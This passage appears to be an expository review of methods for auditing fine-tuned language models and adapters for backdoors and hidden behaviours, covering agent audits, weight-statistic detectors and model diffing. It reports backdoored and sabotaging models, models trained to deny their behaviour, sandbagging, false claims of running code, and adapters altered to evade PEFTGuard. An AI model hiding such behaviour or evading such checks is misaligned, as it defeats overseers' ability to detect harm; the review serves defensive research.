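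Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into models in two ways. Some models learned from 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others from 40,000 invented documents that described it. Models trained like this often admit to the behaviour when asked. According to the researchers' own summary, the conversation-trained models admitted it on about 9% of test prompts and the document-trained ones on about 51%. They therefore trained all the models not to admit the behaviour, using either a milder or a stricter method. After the stricter one, the rates were about 1% and 2%. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of training them in and two ways of suppressing admissions gave 56 models.

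The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly cheap model. It kept a log of its observations and a list of suspected behaviours, which it cut to ten guesses at the end. An audit succeeded if another language model judged that any of the ten matched the real behaviour. Each set of tools got 16 runs on every model, for a total of 896 runs per set.

With ordinary chat, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. It did well on behaviours that appear everywhere, such as flattery, and badly on those that need a particular context. Three further tools let it write the first words of the model's answer, have the model write the user's next message, or have the model continue a piece of text outside any conversation. Used directly, these tools did not help, with success rates of 34.5% to 35.0%. But Sheshadri and colleagues also built versions in which a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied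 prompts at a time and returned all the results. These versions reached 51.6% for answers with a given beginning, 53.2% for user messages and 58.0% for plain text.

The user-message tool, which has the tuned model write the user's side of the conversation, partly made up for the missing data. With chat alone, the agent rarely discovered the special treatment of Anthropic's researchers, because it had no reason to pretend to be one. With the tool, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, like those in its training data, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. It found the special treatment in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one, both with the milder suppression.

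That kind of success depends heavily on how the model was trained. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with the milder suppression, but in only 22.2% on conversation-trained models with the stricter one. With the plain-text tool, it succeeded in more than 80% of runs on document-trained models under either suppression method, probably because continuing a text resembles their training. On the hardest group, nine of the twelve added tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

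An adapter usually learns from examples of its task, and the hospital's summariser presumably learned from notes and their summaries. The conversation-trained models are therefore the better guide to what the engineer can expect, which is probably worse than 58.0%.

The 35.5% for chat also isn't comparable with the 1.4% that Egler and colleagues found for questioning alone, because many of AuditBench's behaviours appear in ordinary conversation, while most of the harmful GPT tunings showed theirs only under special conditions. The AuditBench agent also knew that every model had something hidden and could make ten guesses. None of the 56 models was a harmless control, so the study doesn't measure false alarms. If an agent listed ten suspicions about a sound summariser, the engineer would have to check all ten without knowing whether any was real.

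### Good tools in an agent's hands

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent by checking whether its output contained useful evidence about the behaviour. Some tools that passed this check helped the agent little or made it perform worse. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations.

The agent never tried the basic plain-text tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could choose the first words of an answer, it often chose words that the model would probably have used anyway. Having a second model write the prompts therefore helped, because one call to the tool produced a batch of varied attempts, whether or not the agent would have thought of them.

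Tools can also distract the agent. One of them supplied reports from Petri, an open-source auditing agent that runs many test conversations, mostly about opportunities for serious sabotage. With those reports, the agent questioned the model roughly a third as often, and its overall success rate fell to 30.9%. Its successes rose from 17 to 41 of 64 runs on models that agree with users who are wrong, but fell from 60 to 37 of 64 on models with strong views on animal welfare. Another tool changed a model's internal activity to make it more honest, but the altered models often reported faults they did not have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate dropped to 22.3%.

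The agent can draw the wrong conclusion even from good evidence. One model becomes more and more cheerful as a conversation goes on. Petri's reports described this, but the agent took it for ordinary flattery. It is much easier to recognise evidence for a behaviour that has already been named than to work out the behaviour from the evidence.

A stronger agent would probably make fewer of these mistakes, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), which tested Petri with different resources for auditing coding agents, reports that the behaviour Petri brings out can also depend on the resources it has. Even without knowing what the summariser was trained on, the engineer could tell an agent what it is for and who will use it.

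### An audit with harmless models in the mix

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind test at Anthropic that did include harmless models. The team prepared five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They trained three to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and left the other two harmless. They ran Anthropic's internal version of Petri on all five, with about 700 different starting instructions, and gave the results to a researcher who did not know which models were which.

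The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The researcher identified all five models correctly within two hours, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for the harmless models.

The agent almost always recognised the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but it lost the evidence when it combined thousands of conversations, many of which contained milder, unrelated misbehaviour. The researcher recovered the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores. The engineer could do the same, since a few dozen of the worst conversations take an afternoon to read and may contain evidence that averaging hides.

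Both harmless models scored worse than the version of Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic sells, and one gave a clearly false report when it was supposed to be monitoring another system. A tester who had compared all five models with that version would easily have caught the saboteurs, but would have had reason to suspect the harmless models too. Treutlein and colleagues also note that they had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. The test included only two harmless models, so it gives little evidence about how often such an audit would raise a false alarm.

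### Looking beyond the answers

Two newer methods are meant to work even when the tester doesn't know the right question to ask. Both change the suspect model slightly, so the tester needs either access to its weights or a service that allows further tuning.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tuned Llama 3.3 70B into several hundred models, each with a known behaviour. They then trained a single adapter that, when added to any of these models, made it describe its learned behaviour in answer to a general question. A tester can add the same adapter to a suspect model that has the same base.

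With this tool, an agent found the hidden behaviour in 59% of AuditBench runs, against 53% for the next best tool. The current version of AuditBench reports 58.0% for its own best tool, so the lead may be smaller. The result for nine models that had learned to answer harmful requests written in code, much like two of the harmful GPT tunings, is more striking. Egler and colleagues' agent had learned the code from the training data. Shenoy and colleagues used no training data, and had another model summarise the adapter's answers as five guesses. Over five attempts per model, the guesses included the loss of refusals 57.8% of the time, and at least once for seven of the nine models, but never mentioned the code.

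Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the adapter has a high false positive rate. When a model has none of the behaviours the adapter was trained to report, the adapter tends to report some of them anyway. In a test for deliberate underperformance, it reported such behaviour in 33.0% of answers from two models that did underperform deliberately, but also in 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models that did not. Its reports are therefore better treated as leads to check than as grounds for rejecting a model. The researchers have published their adapters, but a tester whose model has a different base would need to train a new one on hundreds of tuned models.

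In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) instead measure how easily a model learns a suspected behaviour. They fine-tuned five small models to misbehave only when the system prompt suggested that nobody would review the answers. One, for instance, stopped warning users about obvious dangers under that condition. Each model had a matching control without the hidden behaviour, and ten kinds of adversarial prompting failed to distinguish the five models from their controls.

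Kane and colleagues then trained every model briefly on 450 blatant examples of the behaviour, without the special system prompt, while letting only a small, randomly chosen fraction p of the weights change. If e(p) is how strongly the model shows the behaviour afterwards, and e(1) is the result when all the trainable weights can change, they compute

R = e(p) / e(1)

A model that already has the behaviour should need only a small change to show it, so its R should be high even when p is small. With 5% of the weights free to change, all five models showed their behaviour more strongly than their controls did. The comparison fails if too few weights can change, because neither the model nor its control learns anything, or if too many can, because both learn the behaviour equally well.

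The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. An earlier, very large search for prompts had found some that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code that it never ran, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. At p = 5%, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours. Kane and colleagues also distinguished seven AuditBench models from their base, Qwen3-14B, using examples that were only related to the hidden behaviour. They chose these seven partly because the behaviour showed clearly in them, so the other AuditBench models might be harder to distinguish.

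The method would appeal to the hospital's engineer because it works without knowing the trigger. The engineer would still need a specific suspicion, such as that the summariser leaves out warnings, and a set of examples to train on. A summariser has learned to leave things out, so even a sound one might pick up this fault faster than the base model does. A clean adapter for the same task would therefore be a better control than the base model. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared their method with other auditing tools in a realistic audit.

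## Screening adapters by statistics of their weights

The tests described so far all require running the model, and most depend on the tester asking the right question. A weight screen reads only the adapter's file, so it needs no questions, no judge and no knowledge of the trigger. It can take less than a second per adapter on an ordinary CPU. A hub could run it on every upload, and the hospital's engineer could run it before loading the adapter.

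Screening by weight statistics relies on backdoor training changing ΔW in ways that ordinary tuning does not. Several groups have found such differences, and some of their detectors made no mistakes on the adapters they were built for. The same detectors often do much worse when the base model, the kind of trigger or the training method changes.

### From an adapter to a few numbers

The first step is to rebuild ΔW = BA for each matrix that the adapter changes. Each ΔW can have millions of entries, so researchers usually reduce it to its singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of its main directions. They appear when the effect of ΔW on an input x is written as a sum:

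ΔWx = σ₁(v₁ · x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ · x)u₂ + …

Each term takes the part of x that lies along an input direction v, multiplies it by the singular value σ, and adds the result along an output direction u. The singular values are ordered from largest to smallest, and an adapter of rank 16 has at most 16 above zero.

Because B and A are thin, the tester never has to work with the full matrix. A standard procedure, QR decomposition, splits B into Q₁R₁ and the transpose of A into Q₂R₂, where R₁ and R₂ are only 16 by 16. Then

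ΔW = Q₁(R₁R₂ᵀ)Q₂ᵀ

Q₁ and Q₂ each have orthonormal columns (perpendicular and of length 1), so ΔW has the same nonzero singular values as the small matrix between them.

The next step is to summarise the values. Concentration is the largest value divided by the sum of them all. Entropy measures how evenly the total is spread. If πᵢ is the share of the total that belongs to the i-th value, then

H = −Σ πᵢ ln πᵢ

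Suppose one matrix has the singular values 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. They add up to 10, so the concentration is 8/10 = 0.80. The shares are 0.80, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, and the entropy is 0.18 + 0.23 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.71. A second matrix spreads its effect more evenly:

| Singular values | Concentration | Entropy | Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 8.1 |
| 3, 2.5, 2.5, 2 | 0.30 | 1.38 | 5.0 |

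Four equal values would give the highest possible entropy, ln 4, or about 1.39. The last column gives the norm, which measures the matrix's overall size and is the square root of the sum of its squared entries or, equivalently, of its squared singular values. Doubling every entry doubles the norm but does not change concentration or entropy. A tester who forgets the constant s when rebuilding ΔW will therefore get the wrong norm but the right concentration and entropy.

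A backdoor might appear as a matrix dominated by a single strong direction, since one direction could be enough to link one trigger to one response. A task such as summarising notes probably needs many smaller changes.

### A detector with no errors

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector built on this idea. The detector looks at the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) in layer 21. Attention is the part of a layer that brings in information from other words. The detector computes five statistics of ΔW for each matrix, which makes 20 numbers per adapter. The statistics are the largest singular value, the norm, the concentration, the entropy and the kurtosis, which is high when most entries of ΔW are close to zero and a few are far from it.

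A logistic regression combines the 20 numbers into one score between 0 and 1. It first puts them on a common scale by subtracting each number's average and dividing by its standard deviation. It then computes a weighted sum z, and the score is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The researchers set the weights in this sum and the cut-off for the score using adapters they already know to be clean or backdoored.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did this separately for three small models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. For each model they trained 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters to calibrate the detector, and another 50 of each to test it. It made no errors on any of the three.

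No single statistic did this well for every model. Averaged over the four matrices, concentration had an AUC between 0.75 and 0.83 depending on the model, while the norm had only 0.57 to 0.61. Kurtosis was the best statistic for Llama, at 0.98, but concentration was best for Qwen and entropy for Gemma.

For strong backdoors, the weights could also show what the backdoor did. The researchers took the strongest output direction of one Llama matrix and listed the 20 vocabulary items that scored highest along it. When 5% of the training examples were poisoned, the word the backdoor was meant to produce ranked about fifth on average, but at 1% it was almost always missing from the list. The researchers knew which word to look for, whereas a tester would have only the list of 20.

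The detector flagged none of 50 clean adapters, but that doesn't rule out a false positive rate near 6%. At a rate of 6%, it would still flag none of them about 5% of the time (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045). On a hub, that rate would mean 60 false alarms for every 1,000 clean adapters.

The test adapters also closely resembled the calibration adapters. The backdoored ones used the same two kinds of trigger, a rare token and an ordinary-looking phrase, and the clean ones were trained on different examples from four of the eight datasets used for calibration. None of those datasets consists of clinical notes. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector.

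Each new base model also needs its own calibration. Across 2,104 adapters for the three models, the base model affected the statistics more than the presence of a backdoor did. An engineer whose summariser is built on a different base model would have to train hundreds of adapters, some with backdoors, before screening the first one.

Sometimes nobody can train the bad adapters that a detector would learn from. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) addresses this problem for adapters that make image generators produce child sexual abuse material. It proposes training a separate detector for each base model on harmless adapters that differ in a related way, such as the age of the people shown. Other methods need no labelled bad adapters because they compare the tuned model with its base.

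### Triggers the detector has not seen

The engineer can't know what kind of trigger an attacker chose, so a useful detector has to work on kinds it wasn't trained on. Sun and colleagues ran the first large test of this with PEFTGuard in 2024. They made a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters for several base models, and other researchers still use it.

PEFTGuard rebuilds ΔW for the query and value matrices of every layer and feeds all the entries, rather than the singular values, to a neural network that learns which patterns indicate an attack. For Llama-2-7B, that means 64 matrices and about a billion numbers per adapter. The network was 98% to 100% accurate on the kinds of attack included in its training data. With only 100 training adapters, it still reached 97% on one of these kinds of attack.

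Sun and colleagues then trained the network on one kind of trigger and tested it on another. The four kinds were a rare word, a fixed sentence, a particular sentence structure and a biblical style of writing. In 11 of the 12 combinations, accuracy fell to between 50% and 64%, where guessing would give 50%. The AUCs in those 11 were better, from 0.66 to 0.97. In many cases the network still tended to score backdoored adapters above clean ones, but the cut-off it had learned was in the wrong place. A tester would need labelled examples of the new kind of trigger to correct it.

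Training on three kinds at once helped. Accuracy on the fourth kind was 90% to 95% when the training method pushed the network towards features common to all three kinds and three networks were averaged into one.

*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) uses the same collection to compare PEFTGuard with its own detector, which again uses singular values. Attention matrices consist of smaller blocks called heads, and the detector computes 16 statistics for each head in each layer. This gives about 49,000 numbers for a Llama-2-7B adapter, which a logistic regression uses to classify the adapter. The comparison also includes a version of the detector by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. The table gives each detector's AUC on each kind of trigger after training on the other three.

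| Trigger left out of training | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard | Version of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Rare word | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Sentence structure | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Biblical style | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.47 |

The low scores in the last column are weak evidence about the detector that made no errors. The version that Pitzalis and colleagues describe reduces an adapter to five numbers, while the current one keeps 20. The adapters in this collection also change only the query and value matrices, so half of the current detector's inputs would be missing. Unfamiliar triggers can't be the main cause of the low scores, because the tested version scored as low as 0.41 even on a kind of trigger it had been trained on.

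PEFTGuard's scores in the table may also be too low, because Pitzalis and colleagues stopped its training after 24 hours, when it had nearly finished its third pass through the data. Sun and colleagues report AUCs for their improved version of PEFTGuard that average 0.96 on the same four tests, slightly above Z-PEFT's average. Z-PEFT is certainly faster to train, taking about half an hour.

Pitzalis and colleagues also trained one detector on a mixture of datasets, attacks and adapter types. Its AUC was above 0.99 on combinations it had seen, but fell to 0.64 when they left out of training one backdoor that made the model give toxic answers. Backdoors that produce toxic answers are the closest in the collection to the harm that refusal benchmarks measure.

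The type of adapter can matter even more. AdaLoRA is a variant of LoRA that adjusts how rank is divided among the matrices during training. Z-PEFT had an AUC of 0.26 on AdaLoRA adapters when it was trained without any, and PEFTGuard had an AUC of 0.00 when it was trained only on ordinary LoRA. An AUC below 0.5 means that the detector usually ranks bad adapters as safer than good ones. Both detectors scored perfectly once their training included AdaLoRA. The engineer can at least check the adapter's type and rank in its configuration file, and refuse to trust a detector that wasn't trained on that type.

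All these results concern attackers who do not try to evade the test. Sun and colleagues did alter backdoored adapters to get past PEFTGuard. The strongest alterations always succeeded but also weakened the backdoor. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), later work has made PEFTGuard ineffective, and researchers have proved that, for some kinds of model, a backdoor can escape every efficient test.

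### A larger base model

Lelle asked whether a statistic that works on one base model still works on a bigger one. The adapters in this study decide whether a prompt is a prompt injection, meaning text that tries to override a model's instructions. The backdoored ones approve injections that contain the trigger.

For each matrix, Lelle divided the norm of BA by the square root of the number of entries, which gives the typical size of an entry. The score is the standard deviation of these sizes across the 196 matrices the adapter changes, so it measures how unevenly the tuning is spread over the model. The table shows the scores, multiplied by 100,000, for adapters of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

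| Base model and adapter rank | Clean adapters | Backdoored adapters | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, rank 8 | 7.75–8.13 | 8.29–8.55 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, rank 16 | 10.24–10.52 | 10.62–11.19 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, rank 32 | 12.55–12.81 | 13.04–13.43 | 1.00 |
| 7 billion parameters, rank 16 | 5.78–6.32 | 5.73–6.42 | 0.65 |

On the small model, the clean and backdoored adapters never overlap. The second row is the best evidence because it has 4 clean and 30 backdoored adapters, while the other two small-model rows have only three of each. Even in the second row, the gap between the groups is 0.10, but the four clean adapters differ by up to 0.28, so a fifth clean adapter could easily fall on the backdoored side of the gap.

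The cut-off also depends on the adapter's rank. A cut-off that separates backdoored from clean adapters at rank 16 would miss every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flag every clean one at rank 32.

The method fails on the 7-billion-parameter model. A backdoor raised the score by about four times the typical variation among clean adapters on the small model, but by only a quarter of that variation on the large one. Lelle traced the failure to the random seed. Every adapter trained with seed 1, backdoored or not, scored lower than every adapter trained with seed 42. Comparing against more clean adapters would not help, because 11 of the 19 backdoored adapters already score below the highest clean one. Lelle tried 19 statistics on the large model, and the best had an AUC of 0.70.

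Model size may not be the whole reason. PEFTGuard and Z-PEFT succeeded on 7-billion-parameter models, although they use far more numbers per adapter and were trained on far more examples. On Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which is smaller than either Qwen model, Lelle's original statistic scored 0.56 while four others separated the groups perfectly, but the test had only three clean and three backdoored adapters. A useless statistic would separate six adapters perfectly, in one direction or the other, one time in ten, so one or two of the 19 candidates might do so by luck.

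Lelle's results also disagree with the theory that backdoors concentrate in a few strong directions. Measures of concentration had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.64 on the small Qwen model, where measures of size did best. In the study by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, measures of concentration did better than measures of size. The two studies used different models, tasks and matrices, and nobody has yet shown which difference explains the conflicting results. Lelle's entropy results partly support the theory, since entropy was lower in the feed-forward matrices of backdoored adapters, as the theory predicts, with an AUC of 0.92.

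Lelle's backdoor seems to have depended mainly on the feed-forward matrices. Poisoning made them grow by 2% to 3%, compared with 0.4% to 1.4% for the attention matrices. Lelle also ran one backdoored adapter while replacing the outputs of certain matrices with those of a clean adapter. Replacing the outputs of one feed-forward matrix in layers 18 to 21 cut the backdoor's success rate from 73% to 3%, while replacing those of the value matrices never cut it below 47%. PEFTGuard, Z-PEFT and the detector by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues use only attention matrices, so all three could be missing the main cause. However, in Lelle's small-model trial, the average size of the attention changes still had an AUC of 0.90.

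### Running the adapter with many opening phrases

Lelle's second detector runs the adapter. The tester puts each of 21 phrases in front of 60 prompts that the adapter ought to reject, and counts how often each phrase makes it approve them. The tester then calculates the average approval rate over all the phrases, and the gap between that average and the highest rate for any single phrase. Both should be close to zero in a clean adapter.

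On the small model, this separated all 30 backdoored adapters from the four clean ones, even when the exact trigger was not on the list, as long as the list contained phrases similar to it. When the list had no similar phrases, the AUC was 0.91 for the gap and 0.93 for the average, and the two measures detected 25 and 26 of the 30 with no false alarms. The adapters they missed all had fairly weak backdoors. The weight statistic detected all of these, so using both tests together gave no errors on the small model.

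This detector carried over much better to other models. With the cut-off from the small Qwen model, it correctly classified one clean and six backdoored adapters of the larger Qwen model, and one clean and three backdoored adapters of Llama 3.2 1B. It measures how often the adapter gives wrong answers, which means the same thing on any base model, whereas the normal size of a weight change varies between base models.

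The method still depends on the list of phrases. Lelle trained three more adapters with a quite different trigger, and when the list contained nothing like it, the gap was no larger for the backdoored adapters than for a clean one. The average did slightly better, catching two of the three. The choice of base model also matters, because different models can learn to react to different parts of the same trigger. With the same training data, Qwen reacted to a rare word in the trigger, and Llama to the common word at its start.

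The cut-off is also very tight. Lelle set it at a gap of 0.025, which a single phrase exceeds if it causes two mistakes in 60 prompts. The clean adapter in the trial with the new trigger scored 0.031 on the full list of phrases, so the original cut-off would have wrongly flagged it.

A tester might search for phrases automatically instead of writing a list. In an early trial on three clean and three strongly backdoored adapters, Lelle's simple random search separated the two groups perfectly. An older test, STRIP, ranked every clean adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one, for an AUC of 0.00. STRIP adds random text to an input that contains the trigger and treats unusually steady answers as a sign of a backdoor, but in this trial the clean adapters gave the steadier answers.

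The hospital's engineer would find this detector harder to apply than Lelle did. An adapter that only approves or rejects prompts has one obvious kind of error, which a program can count. A summariser can make many kinds, so the engineer would first have to decide which to count, such as missing allergies or invented doses.

### Whether weights reveal lost refusals

The detectors above look for backdoors, but the engineer's summariser is more likely to have accidentally lost some of its base model's refusals. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) tested whether the weights show that kind of damage, using 38 rank-8 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, all limited to the query and value matrices.

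Ten were healthy adapters, which Paul trained to imitate the better answers in a public set of human preferences. He trained another fourteen by direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to teach a model to favour one over the other. He reversed the preferences, so that eight of these adapters learned to favour the more harmful answer and six the less helpful one. Another ten were made by activation steering, which writes a chosen change directly into the weights without training. The remaining four were left over from a pilot study.

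Paul summarised each matrix by its norm, entropy and similar statistics, and measured how closely its main directions matched those of an average healthy adapter. A logistic regression on all of these measures separated healthy from altered adapters perfectly, but the test set had only 11 adapters. Most of the signal came from the directions. In the pilot study, the simple averages were all within 4% of the healthy ones when the adapter's behaviour had changed the most.

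To see whether the scores matched behaviour, Paul ran the HEx-PHI benchmark with a small version of Llama Guard as the judge. The average harmful response rate was 0.266 for the adapters that had learned to favour harmful answers and 0.112 for the healthy ones. Across 24 adapters, the rank correlation between the weight score and the harmful response rate was 0.72. (A rank correlation compares two orderings, and is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated.)

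That correlation mostly reflects two clusters rather than degrees of harm, because the healthy adapters all scored close to 0.001 and the DPO ones close to 0.999. The six adapters that had learned to favour unhelpful answers also scored near 0.999, yet their harmful response rate was only 0.153. A tester relying on the weight score would have judged them as dangerous as the other high-scoring adapters.

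The two clusters may also have a simpler explanation, which is that the classifier learned to distinguish training methods. All the healthy adapters were trained by imitation, and all the altered ones in this comparison by DPO. Testing an adapter trained by DPO on unreversed preferences would have helped to settle this, but the study included none. The weights do contain some information about what an adapter learned, because Paul could also tell apart the two kinds of reversed preference, which differed only in their data.

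The classifier, which was trained on DPO adapters, did even worse on the steered adapters. It rated every one of them as healthier than every DPO adapter, for an AUC of 0.00. Paul concludes that such a monitor needs separate calibration for each training method, but a tester who can't see the training data may not know the method either.

The steered adapters were broken and produced only repetitive gibberish. Llama Guard marked 99.4% of it as unsafe, but GPT-4o rated 300 of the answers and marked none as harmful. If Paul had trusted Llama Guard and included six of these adapters, the correlation would have risen from 0.72 to 0.84, and the weight score would have looked better because of Llama Guard's error. Because the adapters were broken, their AUC of 0.00 doesn't show how the classifier would do on a working adapter from an unfamiliar method.

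Among the adapters that had learned to favour harmful answers, the size of the weight change (ΔW) and the harmful response rate had a rank correlation of about 0.99, and both rose with longer training. Longer training also increased ΔW in the adapters that favoured unhelpful answers, but without a clear rise in harmful responses. A large ΔW therefore indicates danger only if the tester already knows what the training taught.

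Paul altered all these adapters on purpose and did not test accidental damage from harmless data, which worries the hospital most. Such damage may well leave a fainter trace in the weights. *W2T* (2026), a study of what adapter weights reveal about a model's abilities, recommends using such tools as aids and not as final judgments of safety. The engineer has little reason to rely on a weight score to detect lost refusals, because running HEx-PHI's 330 requests on the base model with and without the adapter measures the damage directly. A hub with hundreds of thousands of adapters can't easily test each one this way, so it could use a weight score to decide which to test first.

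## Comparing the tuned model with its base

Most of the weight detectors above learn from labelled examples of backdoored adapters. Model diffing doesn't need such examples, because it compares the tuned model with its base to find what changed.

The tester can compare the weights, which gives ΔW without running either model. The tester can also run both models on the same text and compare their activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Comparing outputs is simpler because it requires only the scores that each model gives to possible next words. These comparisons produce too many numbers to read, so the tester also needs a method that raises an alarm or describes the difference in words.

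### Weight directions as alarms

The weight screens reduced ΔW to a few statistics, mostly of its singular values. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) instead used the output directions of ΔW, u. Each is a direction in which tuning changed a matrix's output. If a backdoor makes the model behave differently when it reads the trigger, the model's activations should then align unusually strongly with one of these directions.

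Zhong and Raghunathan took the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices in every layer. They ran tens of thousands of ordinary conversations through the tuned model and recorded the lowest and highest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two lists of numbers that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.) If the similarity to one direction always stayed between −0.08 and 0.11, and a token in a new prompt scores 0.35, the monitor flags that prompt.

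The false positive rate falls as the monitor sees more normal text. After n − 1 normal texts, the next normal text is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n. It therefore has a chance of 1/n of setting a new low for a given direction and 1/n of setting a new high. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about

2t/n

With 1,000 directions and 50,000 texts, that limit is 4%. The real rate can be much lower, because the formula counts a text several times if it leaves several ranges. Zhong and Raghunathan measured rates of 0.20% to 0.70% on ordinary conversations and 0.07% to 0.39% on exam questions.

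The monitor was tested on nine kinds of backdoored model, all of which answered harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. For eight of them, it had flagged 93% to 100% of the triggered requests by the time the model finished answering. For the ninth, an adapter with several triggers, the paper's table shows 66.67%, although its text gives the 93% to 100% range for all nine. The monitor flagged only 27.27% of the requests to that adapter before it began to answer.

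Zhong and Raghunathan think this happened because two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations, so the monitor would have learned to treat them as normal. They trained a similar adapter with rarer trigger words and describe the result as much better. The share flagged before the answer rose to 52.53%, but the share flagged by the end reached only 69.70%. (The percentages fit a test of 99 requests, which would mean the monitor caught 69 instead of 66.) So common trigger words can explain only part of the problem, although the new adapter also differed from the old one in other ways.

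Monitoring the directions worked better than measuring only how far the tuned model's activations were from the base model's. Zhong and Raghunathan compared the two methods on five other backdoored models. At a false positive rate of 2%, the distance measure detected between 11.5% and 97.4% of triggered requests, depending on the model, while the monitor detected at least 98.7% on all five. When they took the directions from the tuned weights alone, without subtracting the base weights, detection was perfect for some models and close to guessing for others.

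All these figures are for a monitor that runs while the model is in use. It could flag a note containing the trigger when the note reached the hospital's summariser, but the engineer would have to approve the model before then. For an audit before release, the tester can run a large sample of text through the model and read the texts that score highest and lowest along each direction. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that this can find only behaviour that appears in the sample, so the audit will miss the backdoor if none of the texts contain the trigger.

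The audit works better for behaviour that ordinary text triggers. The researchers tried it on a model that others had tuned to forget the Harry Potter books, and many of the extreme texts were about Harry Potter. They also ran a million conversations through three popular chat models and had GPT-5.1 describe what the extreme texts for each direction had in common. For Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 of the descriptions mentioned emoji, compared with one or two for the other models. In a separate test, Qwen used emoji in half its answers, while the other two used them in 26% and 6%.

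The descriptions can leave out topics that were in the training data. One of the three models, OLMo, has public training data, and between 1.7% and 3.7% of it was political, but none of OLMo's descriptions mentioned politics. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the political data may not have changed the model's behaviour much. The hospital's engineer could run the audit on a few thousand of the hospital's own notes. This might show that the summariser treats certain patients or drugs oddly, but the notes would almost certainly not include a secret phrase.

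### Words from activations and outputs

A tester can work without the trigger if the tuning also left a trace in how the model processes unrelated text. The simplest way to translate that trace into words is to use the model's own last step. At the end of its calculation, a language model has one list of numbers, h. It also stores a list w for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Each token's score, or logit, is w · h, and the tokens with the highest scores are the most likely to come next. The tester replaces h with the difference d between the two models and ranks the tokens by w · d. Researchers call this method the logit lens.

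Real lists have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the idea. Suppose d is (2, −1) and the vocabulary has three tokens:

| Token | w | Score, w · d |
|---|---|---|
| whale | (1.5, −0.5) | 3.5 |
| the | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.3 |
| invoice | (−1, 1) | −3.0 |

"Whale" comes first, so the tester would suspect that the tuning had something to do with whales.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 tuned models, ranging from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, with their bases. Twenty had been trained on invented facts, such as a false method of baking cakes, six to give bad advice, six to play a game in which they had to hide a word, and one to express a love of cats. The researchers ran each tuned model and its base on 10,000 random web texts and recorded the middle-layer activations for each of the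 first five tokens. For each token position, they subtracted the base model's activations from the tuned model's and averaged the differences over all the texts. Averaging mostly removes whatever is particular to one text and leaves what the tuning adds to every text.

The researchers decoded this average difference with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts it into the model while the model processes a prompt about repeating words. Of the top 20 tokens from Patchscope, 20% to 80% were relevant to the tuning, depending on the kind of tuning and the model. When the researchers added the average difference to the tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary questions, its answers came to resemble its training data.

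The most striking example is the model that acquired a preference for cats from training data consisting only of number sequences. Another model with the same preference had presumably written the sequences, since this kind of tuning passes on a preference through seemingly unrelated data. Patchscope's top tokens still included "cat" and "kitty". A tester would have found nothing about cats in the training data, so here the comparison was more informative than the data.

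To check whether the words were useful, Minder and colleagues gave them and the altered answers to an auditing agent based on GPT-5. Another model graded the agent's description of the tuning from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 meant roughly that the agent had found the general topic, and higher grades required details.

| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation results only | 82% | 24% |
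| Activation results and 5 questions to both models | 91% | 30% |
| 50 questions to both models, no activation results | 39% | 1% |

The agent did better with the activation results alone than with 50 questions alone. But even the best version usually found the topic and missed the details, which could matter more. For example, an engineer who already knows that a summariser learned from clinical notes wants to know what else it learned.

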